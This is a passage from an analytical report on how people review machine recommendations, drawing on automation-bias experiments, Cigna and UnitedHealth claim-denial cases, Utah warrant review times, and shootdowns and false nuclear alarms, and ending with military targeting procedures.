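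No meta-analysis appears to have isolated the effect of time pressure, and individual experiments have had mixed results. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one in which people predicting students' performance stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time, and another in which time pressure did not significantly change how strongly an initial figure influenced shoppers' price judgments. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, write that research on automation bias in modern AI workplaces remains limited.

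A face-matching experiment shows why it is hard to tell whether time pressure itself makes people rely more on AI advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 members of the public viewed pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. They decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then answered again. They changed their decision in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view, a significant difference. But they had also made more mistakes after the shorter view, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had good reason to change their answers.

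Participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when they had less time (p = 0.29). When the system was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44% after a 2-second view and by 31% after a 10-second view, a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. The experiment included only two system errors at each viewing time, so it had little chance of confirming this difference. An earlier experiment by the same team, using easier faces, found no significant effects.

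Both the pathologists and the face-matchers relied somewhat more on the machine when hurried, but neither group accepted significantly more of its errors. This is better evidence for a modest shift in reliance than for a collapse of judgment, though both experiments had too few errors to rule out an important increase in how often people accepted them. Participants in both had also recorded their own answer before seeing the machine's, a safeguard that a hurried reviewer would probably lack.

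### What carries over to military review

Like these doctors, officers who review targets are trained and have many cases to get through. The medical results suggest that experience would help the officers resist wrong advice but would not make them immune to it. The missed cancers suggest that if software marks civilians near a proposed target, an officer may look less carefully at the images where it has marked none. The unedited patient messages suggest that routine approvals deserve as much concern as difficult ones.

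Most of the other differences between medicine and war make the military task harder. A radiologist can learn over the years where a program tends to fail, because tumours do not adapt to the software. An enemy who discovers such a weakness can exploit it, for example by disguising a vehicle, so an officer's experience of past errors may be a poor guide to the next one.

Doctors can also learn from biopsies and later scans, whereas an officer may never find out who was in a building. Even feedback that arrives a few minutes late can mislead people. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and saw the final result only after a series of decisions. After a poor result, they often blamed the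 wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

A doctor who doubts an AI's answer can often order another test or ask a colleague, and the decision can usually wait a day. An officer may have only seconds before a vehicle drives away or a missile arrives, and either choice puts lives at risk. The pathology experiment came closest to that time pressure, but its participants had an image that contained enough information to answer the question.

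## Approval records from insurers, courts and public agencies

Insurers, courts and public agencies keep records of how long their reviewers take and how often they refuse approval. These records cover real decisions but seldom show whether the decision was correct, so a fast approval may mean that the reviewer was careless or that the case was easy.

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, checks some claims with a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis code, and pays the claim if Cigna's policy accepts the combination. Otherwise one of the company's doctors signs a denial. According to ProPublica, which investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

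ProPublica took the 1.2-second average from internal company documents and did not explain how it was calculated. It was most likely calculated by dividing the time doctors spent signing batches by the number of claims in them. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. If so, doctors did not look at individual claims, and the average does not measure how long they spent reviewing each one.

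The number of denials supports the same conclusion without relying on the average. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If that doctor had spent eight hours every weekday on nothing else, each claim would have received just under ten seconds. These counts come from a spreadsheet column headed "PxDx", which former Cigna doctors said listed denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

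Cigna (2023) defended the process in a public statement that July. The company says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, involves no algorithms or AI, and takes place after the patient has received care. Its fact sheet says that 94% of the claims checked this way are paid automatically and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. None of this contradicts the count of 300,000 denials. If at most 6% of claims ended in denial, Cigna must have put at least five million through PxDx in those two months.

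The 94% also doesn't measure the doctors' judgment, because the software pays those claims by itself. A better measure would be the share of flagged claims that the doctors decided to pay, which neither Cigna nor ProPublica gives. Cigna says its medical directors do review claims whose codes don't match. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that these claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

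A denial can still cost the patient money. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna called unnecessary, even though the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

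PxDx also made it cheap enough for Cigna to deny in bulk claims that it had previously paid without checking. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding to PxDx a nerve test for which it had been paying every claim. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Shereshevsky fears that targeting software will similarly lead armies to attack more targets.

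Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, before the state passed SB 1120. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed March 2027 as the end of arguments over whether the case can be a class action, and the trial is set for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

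### nH Predict and UnitedHealth's physicians

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group allege that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. The lawsuit is not about how quickly the decisions were made. The company's subsidiary naviHealth manages stays in skilled nursing facilities for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. Its staff use nH Predict to help them anticipate how much care a patient will need.

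The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool". It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and that one of about 122 physicians individually reviews any case that might end in a denial.

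If this description is accurate, a physician makes every denial. But the coordinators decide which cases physicians see, so a program that influenced the coordinators would also influence which patients risked a denial. The number of cases each physician had to review in a day would matter too.

The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a contractual promise that humans would make claim decisions. Its coverage documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make them. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether staff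 could depart from the program's forecast without penalty.

The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed, if at all, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at about the same time.

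One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the human review they were promised, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). On this theory, a member would apparently not have to prove that a careful doctor would have approved the care. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from claiming damages over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth raised this defence too late. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification and schedules the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

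### Utah judges with three minutes per warrant

Judges who review search warrants are legally trained and independent of the police, and in Utah they worked just as quickly without any AI. Police there apply for warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed nearly all the electronic applications from March 2017 to January 2020, which went to 119 judges.

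| Outcome | Reviews | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6 minutes 54 seconds |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6 minutes 32 seconds |
| All | 33,465 | 3 minutes 3 seconds |

Judges approved 93% of warrant applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, after officers revised and resubmitted some. These figures exclude withdrawn applications. A tenth of approvals took 57 seconds or less. The approval times are upper limits on reading time, because they include any editing of the warrant and any interruptions.

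Some judges cannot have read everything they signed. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked separately at 1,863 warrants that judges approved within a minute, leaving out resubmissions and routine blood tests for drunk driving. The median application had 1,008 words and the median review took 43 seconds, or about 1,400 words a minute, while adults typically read about 240. A judge who skipped straight to the facts would still have had to read about 440 words, at roughly the speed people reach when scanning a page for a particular word. That might be enough for a familiar kind of case. One judge spent 46 seconds on an application of nearly 2,700 words for a night-time search without knocking, which is much harder to defend.

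Judges took more than twice as long to deny warrants as to approve them. Denials could be quicker, because a judge can stop at the first missing element, so de Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges start out expecting to approve. Paperwork may explain part of the difference, since a judge has to give a reason for a denial, while the system fills in most of an approved warrant automatically.

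The Utah Judiciary disputes the study, telling KSL NewsRadio that the underlying data contained inaccuracies and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). But an average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. For example, nine reviews of three minutes and one of 93 would average 12. The study's own average was about nine minutes after 17 reviews that supposedly lasted more than 60 hours were removed. The median is a better guide to the typical warrant because an application left open over lunch can raise the average substantially.

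Some judges did miss errors because they rushed. One took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "a rose gold iPhone" that did not name its owner, so police could technically have seized anyone's. De Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several that had very little justification. In one, police got permission to take DNA from two people because there was a stolen gun in their car, but did not explain what the DNA would prove. Most of the approvals seemed justified, however, and the study gives no overall error rate.

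Electronic forms are probably not the main reason judges review warrants so quickly. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings, cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, found a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds. Judges on warrant duty in Utah also handle arrest warrants, bail and protective orders, often at night, and the number of applications per day rose by about 16% a year. Removing AI from a decision therefore doesn't guarantee a careful review if the workload stays the same.

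### What a low override rate means

The override rate depends on the machine as well as the reviewer. With the symbols used earlier for the machine's error rate (e), the share of errors caught (c) and the share of correct advice wrongly rejected (w):

override rate = ec + (1 − e)w

A perfect reviewer overrides every error and nothing else, so their override rate equals the machine's error rate. That rate is 1% if the machine is 99% accurate and 15% if it is 85% accurate. The table shows how differently reviewers with the same override rate can perform.

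| Machine accuracy | Reviewer | Override rate | Errors let through per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Catches every error | 1% | 0 |
| 99% | Approves everything | 0% | 10 |
| 85% | Catches every error | 15% | 0 |
| 85% | Catches one error in 15 | 1% | 140 |
| 85% | Rejects 15% of cases at random | 15% | about 128 |

A regulator who saw only a 1% override rate could not tell the first reviewer from the fourth. A high rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful either, since the last reviewer overrides as often as a perfect one but catches only 15% of the errors.

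An override rate is informative when there is separate evidence of the machine's accuracy. In 2014 Poland's employment offices began using a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. If the clerks were catching every error, the program must have been right more than 99% of the time. Such accuracy seems very unlikely for a short questionnaire about something as uncertain as a person's job prospects. The clerks probably left many doubtful profiles unchanged, but nobody can say how many because there is no agreed way to establish which profile was correct.

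Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be attacked again. Officers can overrule it, but officials told The New York Times in 2024 that they accept its score about 95% of the time. A judicial review examined the killings of 98 women whom the program had assessed, and the newspaper found that the program had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk. These deaths are a serious warning, but they don't show how often the program is wrong. If most women receive low scores, many of the killings will be in that group even if the scores are fairly accurate. To judge the officers, an investigator would need to know what evidence they had about each woman at the time, and how they treated similar evidence in cases that ended safely.

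Other records can help distinguish a good machine from an inattentive reviewer. A short review time can rule out a proper check, as with the 2,700-word warrant application, but a long one may include time the reviewer spent on something else. An organization can also plant known errors among the real cases and count how many its reviewers catch, which measures c directly.

Appeals give real cases a second review, but only when someone contests the decision. The original complaint about nH Predict alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. The reversals would show that at least 18 denials were wrong, but the other 9,980 would remain unexamined. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials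 could be far below 90%, though it could also be far above the 0.18% found through appeals.

Comparing reviewers' approval rates can also help. Some Utah judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. If they had received similar applications, some must have been too lenient or too strict. But police officers told de Figueiredo and colleagues that they sometimes held an application back until a judge they preferred came on duty, so the applications may have differed. Randomly assigning applications to judges would make the comparison much more reliable.

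### Which cases become public

The Cigna figures became public because former employees talked to reporters, who also obtained internal documents. The figures describe one of the company's fastest review processes. Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for hospital discharge decisions, according to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' advocacy group. Medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job, but it is long enough to open a file, so the 1.2-second average should not be taken as typical of health insurance as a whole.

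People who sue are a poor sample of those affected, because patients often can't tell from a denial letter how the insurer reached its decision. The judge in the California case accepted Cigna's argument that three of the named plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Other patients may have received PxDx denials without learning of the process. Lawsuits could therefore make the problem look larger or smaller than it is.

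The Utah records are better evidence in this respect because they cover ordinary warrants as well as scandals. An agency could get stronger evidence by having experts with plenty of time decide a random sample of approvals and refusals again, without seeing the original decisions. Nobody can now do this for refusals in Utah. The courts keep approved warrants, but the state appears to delete denied applications within about six months.

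## Investigations of shootdowns and false nuclear alarms

After a shootdown or a false nuclear alarm, investigators can often compare what the machines recorded with what people said and did. Approval records rarely make that comparison possible. In the best-known cases, people have acted against correct data, accepted wrong data and rightly doubted wrong data. Most of the evidence on the shootdowns comes from official inquiries, while accounts of the nuclear alarms combine documents from the time with recollections published years later.

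### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of that claim.

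Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It tracked the airliner's position, speed and altitude and read its transponder, a device that answers radar signals with a code. The airliner sent only a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use, so Aegis never identified it as an airliner. The crew listed it as "unknown assumed enemy", as local orders required for aircraft leaving Iran. Aegis's altitude data correctly showed the aircraft climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. But in the last half minute before deciding to fire, the captain heard that it was descending.

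The crew also trusted a transponder reading that they should have doubted. One operator saw a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters and reported the contact as an F-14. The operator had to adjust the transponder reader by hand to follow the aircraft selected on the screen. Investigators concluded that the operator had selected the airliner but left the reader set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, for almost 90 seconds. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

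Captain Will Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. He told the regional commander that the ship would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. The commander could have refused, but had no live data link to check the report, and agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft. Rogers held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. One officer had jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it. The aircraft answered none of the ship's radio warnings, probably because its pilots were not listening to the emergency frequency.

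The reports of a descent came mainly from a petty officer whose own console would have shown a climb. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed them on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Rogers's large screens could not display altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit what they expect. Investigators also thought the petty officer might have read out distances that others took for altitudes. Either way, the adviser failed to look at the altitude data rather than distrusting them, so "algorithm aversion" poorly describes the error.

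The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much this mattered. The head of US Central Command thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it unlikely to have settled the question. The investigators said only that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information.

A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. The captain considered the aircraft's path, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the precedent of earlier flights. Two of the frigate's crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims and telling an officer, who did not remember hearing this. The Sides was not fighting off boats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. The captain's judgment shows that it was possible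 to read the evidence correctly, but not that Rogers could have done so in the same few minutes.

### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system accepted wrong data and destroyed two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of March 22. Both of its crew died. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their equipment queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, so they fired.

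The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The aircraft's descent towards its base also matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot crew could have refused to fire, but they had little information to base that decision on. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. Their decision to fire may not have been automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because that definition requires contrary evidence within reach. But waiting would probably have helped even without new information from outside, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight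 path changed.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Hawley (2007) traces the Patriot shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. Crews practised routines more than judgment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but adds that the operators were in one sense doing what the Army had taught them.

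Less is public about the second shooting, in which Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries made the same mistake, and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Agreement between two batteries is weak confirmation if both rely on the same classification software. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the military decided against disciplinary action and took more than 20 months to release its findings.

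The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine enemy missiles that Patriot units engaged. The two mistaken shootings amounted to about one in 20,500 flights, but they made up 18% of US Patriot engagements because those units fired at only 11 targets in all. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very accurate classifier can produce a worrying share of false targets. A crew that trusts every warning equally ignores how rare real attacks are. The 18% leaves out any warnings that crews rightly ignored, so it is not the classifier's false alarm rate.

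The board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and a fuller shared picture of the airspace. The Tornado case suggests that operators need better information as well as more control, since the Patriot crew already had a minute in which they could have refused to fire.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On January 8, 2020, an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked US troops in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defences were on high alert for retaliation, according to DW.

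In Iran's account, the missile unit's crew had misaligned its radar by 105 degrees, so the Ukrainian airliner appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator reported a threat to a coordination centre and received no answer. Iranian procedure required an explicit order to fire, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), but the operator fired without one. A second missile followed 30 seconds later.

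Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Revolutionary Guard general who commanded the force responsible, said a few days afterwards that the operator had ten seconds to decide. That figure did not come from an independent inquiry. Even if it is right, it does not explain why the operator treated silence as permission when the rule required an order.

Iran has not given outside investigators enough evidence to confirm the rest of its account either. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) describes the sequence of events as plausible but unsupported by any evidence from Iran. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by Canadian government experts, calls the explanation incomplete. A civil-military coordination centre had civilian radar data and flight information for the airliner, but *Command and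 Control Failures*, part of the same Canadian analysis, notes that Iran has not shown whether anyone passed these to the missile unit. A radar that badly misaligned would also have shown other aircraft in the wrong place, which should have given the unit or its commanders a chance to notice the error.

If Iran's account is accurate, its forces needed approval from both the operator and a superior for each shot, which is stricter than requiring only the operator's approval. The rule failed because the missile could be launched without the superior's approval. A lock like those on US nuclear weapons would have prevented this, but it could also leave a battery defenceless if its radio failed during a real attack.

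### False nuclear alarms, and how people retell them

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and judged the warning false within about six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. The warning came from test scenario data that had entered the live system.

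On June 3, 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed missiles coming from submarines, and the number of missiles kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's sensors showed no sign of an attack, and the displays at different command posts did not match. Engineers later traced the fault to a computer chip worth less than a dollar, which had inserted other numbers into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The same fault produced another false warning three days later.

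The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former CIA director. Gates writes that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the aide reported that the warning was false. June 1980 fits this story better than November 1979, the date given in many retellings, because the 1979 alarm happened mid-morning in Washington. The alarms are well documented, but the details of the call come from what Brzezinski told Gates.

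In the early hours of September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet satellite warning centre when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile engines. Petrov later said the decision took a few minutes and was partly a guess. His stated reasons were that an American first strike would surely involve more than five missiles, the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at that stage, because missiles would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon.

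The incident became public only in the 1990s, and much of what people know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews long afterwards. His job was to assess and report the warning. He had no authority to launch missiles, though popular versions sometimes say he refused to. If he had reported an attack, others would still have had to decide how to respond, and the radars might have shown them in time that nothing was coming. His report of a false alarm removed a serious danger, but nobody can know whether it prevented a war.

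The 1995 alarm began with a real rocket, which scientists launched from Norway on January 25 to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it resembled an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch, far from Russian territory. Yeltsin's statement shows that the alert reached him, but not that he came close to ordering a strike, though later writers have called the episode one of the closest approaches to nuclear war. Some specialists suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it for political reasons.

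### What separated the good decisions from the bad ones

| Case | Time available | What the machines showed | Other information | Who could refuse | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 (1988) | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | Correct altitude; military code wrongly matched to the airliner | Altitude on nearby consoles; the Sides's view of the contact | Captain and regional commander | Fired |
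| Tornado (2003) | About 1 minute | Wrongly, an anti-radiation missile | Very little | Patriot crew | Fired |
| F/A-18 (2003) | Unclear | Wrongly, a ballistic missile | A second battery with the same wrong result | Patriot crews | Fired, violating launch procedures |
| Flight 752 (2020) | Ten seconds, according to an Iranian general | Wrong direction, by Iran's account | Civilian flight data, which may not have reached the unit | Operator and superiors | Fired without approval |
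| US alarm (1979) | About 6 minutes to dismiss the warning | Wrongly, a massive attack | Satellite and radar stations saw nothing | Warning officers; the president for a launch | Rejected the warning |
| US alarm (1980) | Minutes | Wrong and changing numbers of missiles | Sensors saw nothing; displays disagreed | Warning officers; the president for a launch | Rejected the warning |
| Soviet alarm (1983) | A few minutes | Wrongly, five missiles | No radar confirmation yet | Petrov for the report; Soviet leaders for a launch | Reported a false alarm |
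| Norwegian rocket (1995) | Less than 24 minutes | A real rocket of unknown purpose | Norway's notice, which had not reached the radar crews | Russian leaders | Waited |

Time alone does not explain the difference, since Rogers had nearly as long as Petrov. In 1979, the American officers used their six minutes to call stations whose data had not passed through the faulty computer. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable source, and another minute would have helped them mainly because the computer's error might have been corrected in that time. Rogers had a reliable source a few feet away, but he relied on colleagues who did not consult it.

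Expectations affected both good and bad decisions. The Vincennes crew had been warned of an Iranian attack over the July 4 weekend and knew that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, so an approaching aircraft fitted what they feared. Petrov expected a real attack to be massive, and five missiles did not fit that expectation. Relations between the superpowers were very poor in September 1983, so a feeling of safety does not fully explain his decision. Expectations about what a real attack would look like can expose a false alarm, but they would fail if an enemy attacked in an unexpected way.

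Training could encourage either doubt or trust. Petrov was an engineer who knew the satellite system's weaknesses, whereas the Army had not taught Patriot crews about their system's known errors. This fits Hawley's argument better than the view that some people are naturally more sceptical, though Petrov may also have been unusually sceptical.

The danger of waiting probably mattered most. An officer at a warning centre could spend a few minutes checking without giving up the chance to retaliate, at least if some forces would survive an attack, but a ship's captain who waits too long may lose the ship. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired in its own defence. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot. Rogers went into the gulf a year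 later under those rules, with the Stark in mind.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time shortages inherent in a situation from those that superiors create. The Tornado case involved both. The speed of a real anti-radiation missile would have left the crew very little time, but a doctrine of engaging early, which commanders can change, discouraged the crew from using all of it.

The nuclear alarms also had more stages between the warning and the weapon. Petrov and the NORAD officers could stop a false alarm from going further, and if they had failed, a leader could still have declined to launch. At a Patriot battery the same few people judged the warning and fired. The nuclear and air defence cases differ in several ways at once, so the eight cases can't establish which difference was decisive.

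### A Ranger's testimony

Ramos, whose Ranger platoon fired on the wrong location in Afghanistan, had several reports that agreed and no software to consult. Agreement is weaker evidence if each person has heard what the others believe. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the petty officer's claim that the airliner was descending, but it is not clear whether they reached that view independently.

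Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little clutter and sensors can tell objects apart more easily. In ground combat, Ramos argues, a person has to infer intent from context, for example whether a child by the roadside is playing or planting a bomb. The shootdowns are a problem for the first claim because they all took place in the air. Sensors detected the aircraft easily, but it was hard to work out who was flying them and why, which is closer to judging the child's intent than Ramos allows.

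Ramos's account is valuable for showing what it is like to decide under fire, but it is a personal recollection published 17 years later, and memory can fail much sooner. Within three weeks of the Vincennes shootdown, one crew member remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet just before the missile hit. The recorded data showed it falling through that height about half a minute after the hit.

### Few cases, known outcomes

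These cases became known because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they can't show how often human decisions fail. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units in Iraq could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, but the public record describes only two of them in detail. None of these systems used modern machine learning, so the cases are weak evidence of how people respond to software whose errors are harder to anticipate.

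Investigators also know the outcome, so they can pick out the one officer who said "possible COMAIR" from everything else Rogers heard in those minutes. Rogers could not tell at the time which remark would matter. Governments have an interest in what investigations conclude. The US military investigated the Vincennes itself, without the airliner's flight recorders, and found no culpable conduct by its personnel. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs assigned the main responsibility to Iran.

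A later inquiry applied a harsher standard. On December 22, 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement and narrowly missed a second one. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know their identification system was failing, and that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. Navy investigators still called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", based on all the information available to the captain. The 1988 investigators had called Rogers prudent based on the information he had and used. If they had counted everything available on the ship, the correct altitude on the consoles would have weighed against him.

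## Reports from Gaza and the 2026 Iran war

No public record from the wars in Gaza and Iran compares with the Vincennes investigation, which had console data and a timed sequence of decisions. Most of what outsiders know about how officers review the software's targets comes from insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously. The evidence falls into four kinds: official records (including public statements by officials), testimony from named people, testimony from unnamed people, and inference by reporters and analysts. Official statements are not always the most reliable. On March 7, 2026, according to ProPublica, President Trump told reporters that the bombing of an Iranian school was "done by Iran". Four days later The New York Times (2026), citing unnamed officials, reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible.

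### From sensor data to an approved strike

Armed forces often divide targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, uses this version. The table shows roughly what happens at each step and who can stop the process.

| Step | What people do | What software can speed up | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Look for possible targets in images, intercepts and reports | Flagging vehicles, buildings or people | An analyst who rejects the label |
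| Fix | Establish what the target is and exactly where | Combining data from several sensors on one map | An analyst who asks for a newer image |
| Track | Follow the target if it can move | Matching sightings over time | An analyst who doubts it is the same vehicle |
| Target | Check the evidence and the law, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon, seek approval | Ranking targets, matching them to weapons, preparing the file | An intelligence reviewer, a lawyer through advice, the commander |
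| Engage | Attack | Sending coordinates to the unit that fires | The commander, or a crew that can see the target |
| Assess | Find out what the strike hit | Comparing images from before and after | Nobody for this strike, though the findings may prevent the next mistake |

Most of the formal checks are part of the "target" step. In US practice, intelligence staff vet a target by checking the evidence about what it is. Staff then validate it by checking that an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A military lawyer usually advises rather than decides, but a commander who ignores the advice takes a legal risk.

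Staff can do all this weeks before an attack on a fixed building, but they may have minutes or less when the target is a vehicle that may drive away. The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike that a partner country's software has recommended. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds to give advice.

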